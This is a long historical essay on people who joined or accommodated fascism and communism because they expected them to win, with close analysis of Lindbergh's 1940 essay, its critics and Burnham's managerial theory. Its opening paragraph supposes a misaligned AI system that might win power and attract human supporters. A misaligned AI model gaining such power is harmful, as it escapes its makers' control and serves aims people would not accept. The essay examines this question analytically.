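# Joining fascism and communism because they seemed certain to win, and whether belief in AI's inevitability could recruit supporters the same way

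## What it means to side with a movement because it is expected to win

In the 1930s and 1940s, many people came to terms with fascism or communism, and some joined, partly because they thought the movement would win whatever anyone did. Anne Morrow Lindbergh, an American author and the wife of the aviator Charles Lindbergh, gave this belief its lasting name in her October 1940 essay *The Wave of the Future*. James Burnham, an American philosopher, developed it into a theory the following year in *The Managerial Revolution*. The same belief now appears in discussions of artificial intelligence, where some people hold that machines will overtake human beings in any case. This raises the question of whether a person might side with an AI system largely because it looked likely to win, even if it were misaligned (pursuing aims that its makers did not intend and would not accept).

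An inevitability claim is a claim that an outcome will happen whatever people do to prevent it. Taken strictly, it gives nobody a reason to join anything. If fascism was certain to win, a supporter's help made no more difference than an opponent's resistance. Anyone who actively supported a movement because they expected it to win must therefore also have hoped for a reward, feared the victors, or perhaps believed that whatever wins is right. Much of the difficulty of the subject lies in finding out which of these motives people had.

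### Bandwagoning, balancing and the wave of the future

The study of alliances between states has the most developed vocabulary for choosing sides. Bandwagoning means siding with the stronger or rising power, and balancing means joining others to resist the stronger or more threatening one. Kenneth Waltz, whose *Theory of International Politics* (1979) brought the terms into alliance theory, defined them by strength alone: a state balances when it allies with the weaker side and bandwagons when it joins the stronger. Stephen Walt later defined them by threat instead, so that a state bandwagons when it aligns with the source of danger. Using that definition, Walt surveyed alliances in the Middle East and Southwest Asia and concluded that balancing is much more common.

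The political scientist Randall Schweller argued in *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994), an article in the journal *International Security*, that Walt's choice of cases had determined his conclusion. Walt looked only at states under a serious external threat, which excluded any unthreatened state that bandwagons because it hopes to gain. His definition of bandwagoning was also closer to capitulation than to the ordinary meaning, in which people usually join willingly. In Schweller's view, the two behaviours serve different goals. States balance to keep what they have, which takes considerable sacrifice, and bandwagon to get something they want, which usually takes little.

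Schweller sorted bandwagoning by what prompts it. "Jackal" bandwagoners follow an expanding power for a share of the spoils, as Mussolini did when he declared war on France when it was already beaten. States "pile on" when the outcome of a war is nearly certain, either to claim an unearned share of the spoils or because they fear that the victors will punish anyone who stayed out. In wave-of-the-future bandwagoning, a state needs no bribe or threat to side with a power, because it believes that the power represents the future. Schweller's main example is the attraction of communism for poorer countries during the Cold War. He thinks that charismatic leaders, dynamic ideologies, propaganda and victories in battle typically start these waves. He also includes the countries that dropped communism for liberal democracy around 1989, so the category doesn't depend on whether the winning side is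 good or bad.

People who are neither coerced nor bribed can still act out of self-interest. Schweller says that the elites and masses of these poorer countries had rational grounds, because they thought they could profit from communism as the Soviets and the Chinese had. They expected to benefit from living under a system that worked, whereas the jackal expects to gain a piece of somebody else's territory. These gains differ, but both are kinds of profit. Schweller thinks the rarest form is the pure case, in which leaders and their publics simply enjoy "going with the winner" and have no illusions about the winner's merits. He borrows the phrase from a study of American presidential primaries.

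Even his examples of the pure case are open to doubt. He cites Machiavelli's account of the Italian cities and lords who rushed to befriend Louis XII of France once he had taken Lombardy, the south German states that united with Prussia after it defeated France in 1871, and the Austrians who welcomed union with Germany in 1938. But the Italians may also have feared the French army nearby, and German national feeling had drawn many south Germans and Austrians towards a single German state long before those victories. If these are the best examples, the pleasure of being on the winning side has seldom moved whole countries by itself.

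Two of Schweller's claims also don't fit together well. He says that all forms of bandwagoning share the prospect of gain. Yet when he classifies states by how much they will sacrifice to keep or extend their possessions, he places wave-of-the-future bandwagoning among the "lambs", weak or divided states that will sacrifice little for either, and not among the acquisitive "jackals". The classification may be the more instructive claim, because a supporter who risks little to join a movement has little holding him to it when it starts to lose.

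### Kennan's observation and the four motives

Schweller's theory is about states, but the observation he relies on most is about individuals. He quotes George Kennan, the American diplomat and Soviet specialist, as saying in 1947 that a proportion of communism's adherents came to it mainly because they believed it was "the coming thing, the movement of the future". Kennan thought these people expected that surviving the coming days, let alone thriving in them, would require the foresight to climb on the bandwagon early.

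Kennan said this in a lecture at the National War College in Washington on 28 March 1947. The text, printed in his *Measures Short of War* (1991), gives his examples, all from parts of Europe where he thought the communist movement had a marked bandwagon character. He had seen a report from Czechoslovakia that a large share of the party's members had no ideological stake in it. Prominent Frenchmen with no communist convictions, he said, were quietly making themselves useful to the party's leaders. In Carinthia, a province of Austria, Slovene priests signed petitions for its transfer to Yugoslavia, then told foreign journalists that they abhorred the idea but thought it inevitable and could not risk being found in the opposition. Swedish statesmen lent the Soviet Union a billion crowns and, by his account, admitted privately that the loan was protection money.

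These are anecdotes, and Kennan used them to argue that the United States should aid Greece and Turkey. That argument is much stronger if communist support in France and Italy depends on the impression that communism is winning. He offers no estimate of how large the "given proportion" of opportunists was. Still, the cases are valuable because they show that people rarely act from one motive alone. It helps to distinguish four motives.

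Conviction is the belief that the movement's aims are good or its doctrine true. Fear is the wish to escape harm, and it need not be fear of the winner. Schweller cites the Italians at the start of the War of the Spanish Succession, who had no special love for either dynasty and only wanted to avoid being on the losing side. Profit covers office, money, territory, a career and safety for one's business. Expected victory is a motive in its own right when someone sides with a movement because they expect it to win, apart from any conviction, fear or hope of profit.

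By this reckoning, the Slovene priests acted from fear combined with a forecast of who would win, and the Frenchmen from something closer to profit. Kennan's sentence about surviving and thriving combines fear and profit with the expectation of victory. Mussolini's motives for aligning with Hitler were even more mixed. He stood to profit, because Germany supported his ambition to dominate the Mediterranean. But Schweller also quotes the historian Alan Cassels as saying that fascists worshipped strength, so a fascist foreign policy meant siding with the strongest power. For a man who believes that, conviction is hardly distinguishable from the expectation of victory. Japan also had mixed motives when it turned towards the Axis after the German victories of 1940, since it both admired a winner and wanted undefended colonies.

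### Three degrees of response

People who expect the same winner may respond very differently. Non-resistance means declining to oppose the expected winner. Accommodation means adapting to its current or expected rule by paying, trading, keeping one's post, or staying on good terms. Joining means actively working for its cause. The Swedish loan was accommodation. The Czech party members had joined, at least on paper, and the priests were somewhere between, since they lent their names to a cause they disliked.

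The distinction matters because a forecast alone supports the lower degrees far better than the higher. Someone who thinks resistance is hopeless has a reason not to resist, but no reason yet to work for the other side. Evidence that many people were resigned therefore doesn't show that many were recruited, and accounts of the period that treat the two as the same will exaggerate what belief in inevitability can do. The lower degrees can still do harm, because a movement that meets no resistance needs fewer active supporters, and each state or person that gives way makes the forecast more convincing to the next. Schweller compares the process to a ball rolling down a slope, with early success producing more success.

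Neither of the two writers who did most to spread the idea joined a fascist movement. Lindbergh's position was non-resistance. Time's *Mrs. Lindbergh Speaks Out* reported that she deplored the evils of the totalitarian systems but thought an American crusade against them was hopeless and that the country's task was peaceful reform at home. Kirkus Reviews, which dates the essay's publication to 3 October 1940, read it as a statement of isolationism and predicted that some readers would find it defeatist. Her husband went further into politics, but he too opposed fighting Germany without joining its cause. In April 1941, according to American Heritage's *1941 Fifty Years Ago*, he became the star member of the America First Committee, which campaigned to keep the United States out of the war, and said in a speech that Britain was doomed.

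Burnham's case is odder, because he had just left a movement that claimed history was on its side. Until 1940 he was a leading follower of Leon Trotsky, who opposed Stalin's rule but wanted socialists to defend the Soviet Union in war. *Burnham's Letter of Resignation* (Weber, 1940) calls him the chief theoretician of a group that refused to accept the decisions of the Socialist Workers Party's convention that April. According to *Burnham's Managerial Revolution* (Hansen, 1941), the group said it would no longer submit to the discipline of a party that stood for defending the Soviet Union. Weber and Hansen were hostile former comrades, but Burnham himself wrote on 21 May 1940, in his *Letter of resignation from the Workers Party*, the new party that came out of the quarrel, that he could no longer regard himself as a Marxist. According to George Orwell's *Second Thoughts on James Burnham*,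 he wrote *The Managerial Revolution* that same year. He did not join any of the victors he forecast in it.

### The events that moved expectations

In *The Theory of the Managerial Revolutions* (1941), Burnham doubted that so much had happened in any earlier decade: Stalin's system had hardened in the Soviet Union, the Nazis had come to power, Roosevelt had launched the New Deal, Japan had invaded China, and a new world war had begun. We need only a few dates to follow how the prospects of fascism and communism looked to people at the time.

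The Depression began in 1929. By early 1932 some six million Germans were unemployed, and by 1933 so was about a quarter of the American labour force. The Soviet government had launched its first five-year plan in 1928, so it was building factories while Western ones were closing, and many visitors saw the contrast as evidence against capitalism. The famine of 1932–33, which killed millions of Soviet citizens, made much less impression abroad. Hitler became chancellor of Germany on 30 January 1933. In August 1939 Germany and the Soviet Union, until then sworn enemies, signed a non-aggression pact, and Germany invaded Poland a week later.

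Germany attacked in the west on 10 May 1940, and France signed an armistice on 22 June. Belief in a German victory peaked over the next twelve months, when Britain was the only great power still fighting Germany. Then in 1941 Hitler attacked the Soviet Union and declared war on the United States, which, as Schweller notes, brought together the only coalition strong enough to beat him. Between November 1942 and May 1943 Germany and its allies lost at El Alamein, at Stalingrad and in Tunisia. In a speech of May 1943 that Schweller quotes, Hitler still told his party's regional leaders that great victories lay ahead and that world domination would then be "practically certain".

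### A test by timing

These reversals make a rough test possible. If people support a movement because they expect it to win, support should rise and fall with the movement's fortunes even when its programme stays the same. The Nazi programme was the same in July 1940 as it had been in April, so it cannot explain any new support Germany gained in between. The defeats of 1942–43 allow the opposite test, of whether support fell as Germany's fortunes did. Kennan likewise predicted that once people began to doubt that communism would succeed, supporters would jump off "in droves", and those who could not jump, or did not care to, would be demoralised and disloyal.

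The weakness of the test is that profit and fear follow fortunes too. A little notation makes the point. Let *p* be the chance that a person gives the movement of winning. Let *C* be the value of acting on conviction, *R* the rewards the winner will hand out to friends, *H* the harm it will do to those who held back, *V* the satisfaction of being on the winning side, and *L* the penalty for having backed it if it loses. The value of siding with the movement is then roughly

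*C* + *p*(*R* + *H* + *V*) − (1 − *p*)*L*.

When *p* rises, the whole expression rises by an amount that depends on the sum of *R*, *H*, *V* and *L*. A surge of support after a victory therefore shows that something besides fixed conviction influenced people, but not that it was *V*. A shopkeeper who joined a party the month it won may have admired a winner, wanted a licence, or feared that his windows would be broken.

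Conviction can also change. Marxist doctrine had predicted a crisis of capitalism, so the Depression made it more credible. Someone who found it more believable in 1932 than in 1928 was responding to evidence, even if the evidence was poor. In such cases *C* changes with *p*, and it is hard to tell a sincere convert from an opportunist only by when they joined.

The test can also fail to detect support that depends on expecting victory. People who believe in a law of history may see a defeat as a delay, so their estimate of *p* hardly changes. Censorship can keep bad news from them. Leaving may also be dangerous, so people may remain members after they stop expecting the movement to win.

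Some comparisons are better evidence of motive than dates alone. Where the movement had no power to punish or reward, such as among the public in a distant neutral country, a swing towards the winner is harder to attribute to fear or profit. What people wrote at the time is better evidence than what they said after the defeat, when both fear and inevitability were respectable excuses. The Nazi-Soviet pact of August 1939 allows another comparison, because Soviet policy reversed while Soviet power, if anything, grew. Communists who left the party over the pact had belonged at least partly because of what it stood for, while those who stayed may have had other reasons.

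## Anne Morrow Lindbergh's essay of 1940 and the replies to it

Anne Morrow Lindbergh published *The Wave of the Future* in the autumn of 1940, when Germany was winning the war. She lived in a neutral country an ocean away, where Germany had no means of punishing or rewarding her, so the essay is useful evidence of how much a belief about the future could influence someone with little to gain or fear. She subtitled it *A Confession of Faith*, kept it to 41 pages and asked readers not to regard her as a specialist in history, economics or foreign affairs. Readers disagreed about its meaning from the start, partly because she wrote so tentatively, but her argument has definite steps.

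### The steps of the argument

Lindbergh began by asking why the tragedies of the day had come and what one should do about them, which she took to be every thinking person's question. She thought the war was a symptom of a vast revolution, which she compared with the French Revolution. She deplored the violence of both revolutions but thought both were fundamentally necessary. She described the war as a fight between the "Forces of the Past" and the "Forces of the Future".

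She then explained the dictators' success in the passage that Time printed. She wrote that the leaders of Germany, Italy and Russia had "somehow" discovered how to use new social and economic forces, and that they had felt the wave of the future and "leapt upon it". She was vague about what the forces were. Carl Joachim Friedrich (1941), a German-born political scientist at Harvard, replied in the Atlantic that January with *We Build the Future*. He complained that she credited the dictators with "great ideas" but never gave an inkling of what the ideas might be. His reply also preserves many of her phrases.

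Lindbergh did not deny the dictators' crimes. She called the evils of their systems "scum on the wave of the future", rather than the future itself. She allowed that those who defended the Christian, democratic and capitalist world were right, but only "relative to that small stage at which they are looking". She guessed that a new conception of humanity, perhaps even an ultimately good one, was beginning to emerge behind the upheavals.

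She then turned from describing what was happening to saying how people should respond, and gave two reasons against resistance. The first was that it would fail. She wrote that there was "no fighting" the wave, and compared people facing it to children in front of a gigantic breaker. The second reason was moral, or perhaps biological. In the passage given by WIST (2022), a collection of quotations, she argued that nature punishes no sin more implacably than resistance to change, because change is the essence of living matter, and to resist it is "to sin against life itself".

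She argued that America should stay out of a hopeless crusade and reform itself, and that true security lay only in "growth, reform, and change". In her last paragraph she asked Americans to reaffirm their principles and extend them, which she called a creative act that would take labour, patience and pain. This ending fits badly with the middle of the essay, where Americans could only watch the wave come in, because it asks them to shape what comes after it.

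### What she wrote and what critics took her to mean

The essay cost a dollar and quickly became the best-selling non-fiction book in the country. Its sales reflect interest but not necessarily agreement, since Lindbergh was one of the most famous women in America and her husband was campaigning against the war. Kirkus Reviews thought that nobody would question the dignity and beauty of the text, and that some would find it as fine a statement of the spiritual side of isolationism as anyone had made. Lindbergh's own mother was not persuaded. Time reported that Mrs Morrow hurried from the hospital where Lindbergh had just had her fourth child to speak at a meeting in support of sending England bombers, torpedo boats and all possible aid.

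Criticism of the essay soon grew harsher. The essayist E. B. White attacked its logic in December 1940. In April 1941 Harold Ickes, Roosevelt's Secretary of the Interior, called the booklet "the bible of every American Nazi, Fascist, Bundist and Appeaser" (Bundists were members of the pro-Nazi German American Bund). When Lindbergh's next book appeared in March 1944, the publisher printed only 25,000 copies, significantly fewer than of her earlier books, because of the reputation the essay had given her.

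The effect of her husband's fame is easier to measure than the effect of her argument. American Heritage says that the America First Committee grew from 300,000 members to 800,000 as soon as he joined it. Many of the new members had no sympathy with Germany, so the figure does not show how many people thought fascism was the future.

Some critics simplified Lindbergh's opinion. Cash (1941), in *Wave of the Past* in the Charlotte News, first said that she accepted Nazism as "the necessary shape of things to come". In the next paragraph he corrected himself, writing that perhaps it was more accurate to say she saw Nazism and the other totalitarian systems as necessary stages on the way to a new order. He also granted that she definitely repudiated Nazi cruelty. He was less careful when he wrote that she thought democratic society incurably ill, since she would hardly have urged Americans to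 reform it if she believed that. Fifty years later, American Heritage described her as "dreamily equating" the sins of the totalitarians with those of the democracies. Her text gives some support to this description, because she called resistance to change the sin that nature punishes hardest, and she was referring to the democracies.

Ickes's label was unfair, because Lindbergh's essay neither praised a fascist programme nor asked Americans to adopt one. But the critics had some grounds for associating the essay with fascism. She had put England, France and the United States on the side of the past, and had written of "the new world of fascist Europe". Readers who thought she expected fascism to win had read her correctly, even if she hoped that something better would come of it.

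It is harder to say how much the forecast moved her. Profit is an unlikely motive, since she had nothing to gain from Germany and lost a good deal at home. But she wrote in support of her husband's campaign, and Time remarked that she was saying gently what he had been saying loudly and awkwardly. In a private letter she had also called Hitler "a very great man, like an inspired religious leader", and not greedy for power. She therefore had loyalty and some admiration as motives, as well as her belief in a wave, so her case cannot show that expecting one side to win is enough by itself, even to make someone stop resisting it.

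### Whether the conclusion follows

Lindbergh's argument needs three premises: that a great change in society is under way and nobody can stop it, that the governments of Germany, Italy and Russia are riding on that change, and that fighting those governments means fighting the change, which is hopeless. The third could be false even if the first two are true, because those governments could be defeated while the change continued.

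The change Lindbergh forecast may have been towards more economic planning and a larger state, as many people believed in 1940. Friedrich himself said that only a blind man could deny that industrial society was becoming more socialised. But that trend did not determine which kind of government would carry out the change. After 1945, when the regimes in Germany and Italy were gone, an elected government in Britain nationalised several industries and set up a national health service. On that reading, one can accept a good part of Lindbergh's forecast about society and still reject everything she concluded from it about the war.

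Her own distinction between the wave and the scum makes the difficulty worse. She needed to separate the dictators' methods from the future when she wrote about their crimes, but to identify the dictators with the future when she wrote about the war. If their methods were only scum, people could fight the dictators without fighting the future, and the case against a crusade would lose its main support. If fighting the dictators did amount to fighting the future, their methods belonged to the future too, and she could not set the evils aside so easily.

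A likely victory does not make resistance useless either. Resistance is useless only if *p*, the movement's chance of winning, is about the same whether its opponents fight or not. After the fall of France, an American could reasonably have put Germany's chances at, say, 80 per cent if the United States stayed out. The decision depended on how far American help would lower that figure, which a theory about the direction of history cannot show. One would have to ask about aircraft, shipping and whether Britain could hold out. Even if defeat were certain, resistance might be worthwhile because it could postpone the defeat or secure better terms.

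Some arguments for staying out of the war did not depend on a wave of the future. Lindbergh wrote that nobody could save civilisation simply by going to war, and one could add that a war might damage democracy at home and kill a great many people. Reasonable people held these views, and Friedrich agreed with the remark about civilisation. But these are judgements about what a war would do, and new facts can overturn them. By adding the wave, Lindbergh presented a debatable judgement about one war as something closer to a law of nature.

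### Whether change deserves obedience

Friedrich mainly objected to the step from "this will come" to "it is a sin to resist". He argued that whether resistance is wrong depends on where the change is going. It was no sin to resist the Turks at Vienna or the Persians at Thermopylae, but on the Christian view Pilate did sin in rejecting Christ, who also represented change. People can call resistance a sin only by reference to what they value, so the fact that the Nazis represented change was not enough to decide whether to oppose them.

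This seems decisive against the moral half of her argument, but it doesn't answer her claim that resistance will fail. The Greeks at Thermopylae lost, and a person might admire them and still decline to imitate them. Friedrich answered the claim of futility with the conviction, which he thought basic to Christian ethics, that the future is what each person makes it. That is a statement of faith rather than a reply. Individuals often cannot change the outcome of a war, however creative they are, though a nation with the industry of the United States was better placed to do so.

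Her appeal to biology is also open to attack. Friedrich asked whether much of life was not resistance to change, and it plainly is, since an animal keeps its temperature steady and heals its wounds. Cash traced her outlook to Oswald Spengler, the German author who popularised the idea that societies, like organisms, flower, age and die. Cash thought Spengler's only evidence was that past empires had risen and declined, and that the rest was an assumption drawn from false parallels with natural science. Cash was guessing at the source of her ideas, but his criticism applies to the passage on living matter whether or not she took it from Spengler. Karl Popper's later criticism of historicism, the doctrine that history follows laws that can be used to predict its course, is more fundamental because it denies that anyone could know the direction of history.

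### Whether the dictators were new

Other replies did not challenge the idea that there was a future to be served, but disputed who represented it. R. H. Markham, a former minister and newspaperman who had lived in the Balkans for many years, called his 1941 answer *The Wave of the Past*. The University of North Carolina Press sold the 55-page paperback for 25 cents, a quarter of the price of Lindbergh's book. Cash thought it the most effective answer yet published, and said it showed that nothing in Nazism was new. Brutal coercion, regimentation and the doctrine that only the state matters were as old as Sumer and Babylon. In practice, "the state" in such systems meant a small group of favoured people who held power.

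Friedrich made a similar argument but drew more on history. He called the dictators' movement the most extensive reactionary movement on record. He saw the Führer principle, by which followers owe their leader unquestioning obedience, as a disguised return to the bond between serf and lord. He pointed out that it was strongest in countries that still had many remnants of feudalism: Germany, Italy, Spain, Russia and Japan.

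Friedrich also turned Lindbergh's comparison with the French Revolution against her. He asked whether the British had been wrong to resist Napoleon, who too was part of a vast revolution. In his analogy, Danton and Robespierre correspond to Lenin, Trotsky and the German revolutionary Karl Liebknecht, while Stalin, Mussolini and Hitler correspond to Napoleon, in whom reaction triumphed over the revolution. He wrote of the analogy that "we cannot be sure about it" and warned that historical analogies are dangerous when people draw them with current events in mind.

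These replies probably reassured readers, but they prove less than they seem to. The age of tyranny does not show that it will lose, and five thousand years of coercive government suggest, if anything, that it is rather durable. The regimes of the 1930s were also new in some ways, since they had radio, mass parties and modern police forces, which Sumer lacked. The argument from age does weaken one part of Lindbergh's case. She had asked readers to excuse, or at least look past, present evils for the sake of something new that was trying to be born. If the regimes were only restoring an old form of rule, readers had no such reason to overlook those evils.

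Cash also asked whether anybody actually believed that life under the Nazis, the Russians or the Italian Fascists was better than life had been in Scandinavia before Hitler's armies arrived. This comparison is plainer because it depends only on how people live under each system, regardless of which is old or new.

### Whether democracy was failing

The Depression gave Lindbergh's picture much of its force. If democracies could not feed and employ their people, the future seemed to belong to whoever could. Franklin Roosevelt took up this point in his third inaugural address on 20 January 1941. In the transcript published by the Miller Center, a research institute on the American presidency, he spoke of men who think that tyranny and slavery are now "the surging wave of the future" and that freedom is receding. He named nobody, but the phrase was by then so closely tied to Lindbergh's best-seller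 that listeners could hardly miss the reference. Lindbergh, however, had never called tyranny or slavery the wave. Roosevelt was applying her phrase to what she had called the scum on it.

As evidence, he said that eight years earlier a "fatalistic terror" had seemed to freeze the life of the republic, and Americans had then acted quickly and boldly. They had come through the crisis with the Constitution's three branches working, the Bill of Rights intact and elections free, he said, and those who had predicted the downfall of American democracy had been wrong. This is a good kind of reply to an inevitability claim because it cites a similar forecast that proved false. The case was weaker on economics than on politics. Unemployment was still far above its 1929 level, and a sceptic could answer that rearmament was bringing the recovery that the New Deal had not.

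Roosevelt went beyond the evidence when he said that democracy "cannot die" and was in the end the most unconquerable form of human society. Markham, in Cash's account, likewise described humanity as fumbling slowly towards the light, with setbacks but always in the same direction over the long run. Friedrich closed by claiming that democracy embodied the forces of the future, a few pages after he had insisted that the future is what people make it. All three were answering a claim that history was on the dictators' side, and all three ended up claiming that it was on their own. This may have been sensible persuasion, because if people are reluctant to back a loser, a speaker who wants them to resist has to convince them that resistance can win. Pollsters at the time asked Americans which side they expected to win the war. But the promise that democracy cannot die is no better supported than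 Lindbergh's wave of the future, and a public that believed it too literally would have had as little reason to exert itself.

Friedrich had a better argument about reform at home, which he and Lindbergh both wanted. He accepted that fighting to save American civilisation was useless unless Americans also improved it, but he doubted that they could improve it while the dictators were at work. Resources urgently needed for social reform were going into a colossal armament programme. Some people were proposing to abandon democracy temporarily in order to save it, and more and more of them were calling their political opponents dictators and fifth columnists. On this view, Americans could not follow Lindbergh's advice to stay out and reform, because the threat abroad was already determining what they could do at home.

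Lindbergh could have answered that those burdens came from preparing for a war that America did not need to enter. The disagreement is then about whether a victorious Germany would have left the United States in peace. That depended on Hitler's intentions and on how far German power could reach, and neither Lindbergh's image of a wave nor Friedrich's faith in creative acts could settle it.

### Her own answer

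Lindbergh replied in the Atlantic in June 1941 with an essay, "Reaffirmation", in which she denied that by the wave of the future she had meant fascism, Nazism or communism. The sentence about scum supports her denial, as does the last paragraph of the 1940 essay, which Friedrich had already quoted with approval as "the democratic view". He had predicted that on reflection she would adopt an interpretation close to his own.

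The denial cleared her of Ickes's charge but weakened her case for staying out of the war. If the wave was a broader change that a democracy could meet in its own way, then an American who fought Germany was not resisting it, and she had to defend staying out on other grounds. Her essay became harder to defend that same month, when Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June. Two of the three governments she had described as leaping on the same wave were now trying to destroy each other, and at least one of them would lose even if the wave was inevitable.

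### Lawrence Dennis and the open case for fascism

Lawrence Dennis, a former diplomat and adviser to a banking trust, had reached stronger conclusions from similar premises. In *Is Capitalism Doomed?* (1932) he wrote that capitalism had grown too large and too international and needed severe limits. In *The Coming American Fascism* (1936) he named fascism as the system he expected to replace it, and he made the case again in *The Dynamics of War and Revolution* (1940). He held that liberal capitalism was finished and that a single party would have to plan the economy. He also treated fascism, communism and the New Deal as versions of the same thing. Life magazine called him "America's No. 1 intellectual Fascist" in January 1941.

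Dennis maintained that he was only examining fascism and predicting that it would come to America. His readers and associates had reason to take him for an advocate, since he argued that one-party planning was essential as well as likely. Yet he never founded a fascist party or tried to join one. His defence shows how a forecast can let someone recommend a thing without taking responsibility for it. It did not stop the government from indicting him for sedition in 1944, along with a mixed group of isolationists and pro-Nazi agitators. The case ended in a mistrial after the judge died. Dennis later repudiated his views of the period.

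According to the quotation site Quotewise, the American broadcaster Rachel Maddow has said that Dennis wrote at least part of *The Wave of the Future*. Lindbergh knew him well enough to describe him as sensitive and badly hurt, and their arguments overlap. Neither fact is evidence that he wrote any of it, and these ideas were common enough in 1940 for two people to arrive at them separately.

The public treated the two books very differently. A reviewer in the Partisan Review, a left-wing literary journal in New York, asked in 1941 why Americans had run away from Dennis's serious discussion yet welcomed a smaller, sugar-coated dose of the same poison from Mrs Lindbergh. He answered that anti-fascist intellectuals were running away from their own bad conscience. Many of them, he said, privately believed that fascist methods dealt better with mass unemployment and tacitly agreed that such methods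 would be necessary in wartime, so they had no answer to Dennis. He noted that even Dorothy Thompson, a prominent anti-Nazi columnist, now described the Nazi war as a world revolution. He thought that people who conceded this had already abandoned the cause of democracy as it then existed, whether they meant "revolution" as praise or blame.

There are simpler explanations for the difference in sales. Lindbergh was famous, and Cash suspected that people listened to her mostly because she wrote well. She also asked her readers only to oppose entering the war, which a great many Americans already did, whereas Dennis asked his to accept the end of American democracy. The reviewer gave no evidence about what the intellectuals privately believed, and his claim about the word "revolution" repeats Lindbergh's mistake. Thompson could call Nazism a revolution and still want to defeat it, as the British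 had fought Napoleon.

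## Burnham's managerial revolution and Orwell's criticism of it

Burnham (1941), in *The Managerial Revolution*, specified the forces carrying the dictators forward, which Lindbergh had left vague. He argued that a new class was taking control of industry all over the world, that Russia and Germany were early examples of the society it would build, and that the United States was heading the same way. He wrote nearly all of the book in 1940, so readers in the spring of 1941 found a theory under which Germany's victories were to be expected.

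The publishers made the most of this. In *Burnham and His Managers*, Gates (1941) described a considerable stir and a clever publicity campaign that presented Burnham as a man who knew what the future society would be like. Gates was a hostile source. His review appeared in The New International, a Trotskyist journal that Burnham had once co-edited, as Le Blanc recounts in *From Revolutionary Intellectual to Conservative Master-Thinker*. But Burnham recalled that people who heard him lecture on the theory generally told him they had been thinking the same thing.

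### Who the managers are and why they should win

Burnham defined a social revolution as a period when a society's main institutions, dominant beliefs and ruling group all change unusually fast. Capitalists had replaced feudal lords in such a period, and he thought managers were now replacing capitalists.

Burnham used the word "manager" narrowly. In his example of a car company, the managers are the production managers and plant superintendents who organise the materials, machines and labour to build the cars. He excluded executives who set prices and look for profit, financiers who control companies through banks and boards, and shareholders. He classed scientists and engineers as highly skilled workers unless they also directed production. In government, the managers are the administrators and bureau heads who run public enterprises.

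Burnham's argument that managers would rise to power depends on what it means to own something. A man owns a house, he wrote, if he can keep other people out of it and has first claim on the shelter or rent it provides. Owning a factory likewise means controlling access to it and taking a preferential share of what it produces. He thought a group that controls access for long enough will use that control to take the larger share. In the big corporations, different people now held the two rights. Rich families still drew the most income, but they had withdrawn from production into finance, and often from finance into near-retirement, while managers ran the plants. Burnham thought this imbalance could not last and that the managers would eventually take the larger share too.

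Burnham's best figures came from Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means, who had studied the 200 largest American corporations outside banking. They judged that in 1929 management controlled 65 per cent of these companies, with 80 per cent of the total assets, while owning only a small part of the shares. This shows that shareholders had lost control, but not that Burnham's managers had gained it. He acknowledged that by "management" Berle and Means mostly meant top executives. He had placed these executives outside the managerial class, and he thought that banks often controlled them.

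Burnham also argued that modern production needs managers but could easily do without financiers and shareholders. This is a weak reason to expect managers to rule, since Roman estates needed slaves, who did not rule them. An indispensable group has power only if it can refuse to work and nobody can easily replace or coerce it.

### Russia, Germany and the New Deal

According to Burnham, managers in any country have to strip the capitalists of power, get the masses to accept the new order, and compete with the managers of other countries. He thought Russia and Germany looked so different mainly because they had tackled the first two tasks in opposite orders.

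The Russian revolution eliminated the capitalists at once. Elected workers' committees briefly ran the factories. The government then gave technical direction to specialists but left the committees a veto. It later took the veto away, and in 1938 it abolished the committees. The Nazis subdued the workers first, with the support of capitalists who feared a revolution like Russia's, and then turned on the capitalists. German owners kept their share certificates, but state boards decided what they made, what they charged and where they invested. Burnham cited an estimate that profits and interest had fallen to 5 per cent of German national income, compared with 20 per cent in the United States, though he warned that the statistics were unreliable.

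Burnham called the New Deal more primitive than fascism or communism and denied that it was even a direct American analogue of them. But he thought it was moving in the same direction. Direct government enterprise had doubled its share of national income in five years, executive bureaus were taking over the work of Congress, and the ablest young administrators in Washington believed they could run things and liked doing so. According to *The New Elite*, a chapter of a Cornell University Press book on Burnham, his central claim was that fascism, communism and the New Deal belonged to one larger and predictable trend.

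Countries can change in similar ways without ending up with the same system. The United States had far more regulation in 1940 than in 1930, but it still had contested elections, independent unions and private firms. Burnham treated these as leftovers that would disappear, but only someone who already accepted his theory would have reason to expect that.

Burnham's definition of ownership also poses a problem for his argument about Russia. A Soviet factory director controlled access to the plant only until the party dismissed or arrested him, so by that definition the party leaders were the real owners. Orwell mentioned a similar objection and thought it secondary, since oppressed people will not much care whether their rulers are managers or politicians. But the difference would matter a great deal to a production manager who welcomed the new order because he expected to rule it.

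### Three super-states and the argument from war

Burnham based his forecast of world politics on where advanced industry was concentrated, which was in the north-eastern and north-central United States, in north-central Europe, and in Japan with part of eastern China. Only these areas could make the goods needed to fight modern wars, so he expected three super-states, each centred on one of them, to replace the many sovereign states of the capitalist world. He ruled out a single world state because nobody could administer or police the whole planet, and because its peoples were too different. He expected the three super-states to fight over the rest of the world, but none would be able to conquer another.

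Burnham also expected war to spread the managerial system. If one kind of economy can produce guns and another only bows and arrows, every country must adopt the first or lose to a country that has. He thought the fighting of 1939–40 had shown that managerial economies were better at war. On this view, the democracies could defeat Germany only by becoming more managerial than Germany was.

Burnham's argument is better than Lindbergh's appeal to nature, because it gives a mechanism that works even if nobody wants the result. But it assumes that an economy organised for modern war must also give up private ownership and democracy. The United States imposed heavy controls on industry after 1941, much as Burnham expected, but it kept private firms and elections, far outproduced Germany, and lifted most of the controls soon after the war.

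It is less clear how inevitable Burnham thought managerial society was. He said he had no sympathy with determinism and that human wishes and decisions are among the causes of history. But he thought they could be predicted, as a hot-dog seller predicts what a football crowd will eat. To avoid managerial society, most people would have to want peace, plenty and freedom, know how to get them, and be brave and self-sacrificing enough to act. He saw no evidence that they would meet all these conditions. So he expected the managers to win because people would not do what was needed to stop them, which is a weaker claim than that nothing could stop them.

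Burnham had long held that no statement about the world is more than probable. Le Blanc quotes George Novack, a former comrade, who recalled that Burnham had used this principle against the Marxist belief that socialism was historically necessary. Burnham repeated the principle in his 1941 book, and asked only that readers judge his theory more probable than its rivals. But elsewhere in the book he called the change irreversible and the general outcome of the war assured. A writer for Mises Wire, a free-market commentary site, sees a remnant of Marx's fixed stages of history in such passages. Few readers can have thought they were reading about probabilities.

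### The forecasts and what happened

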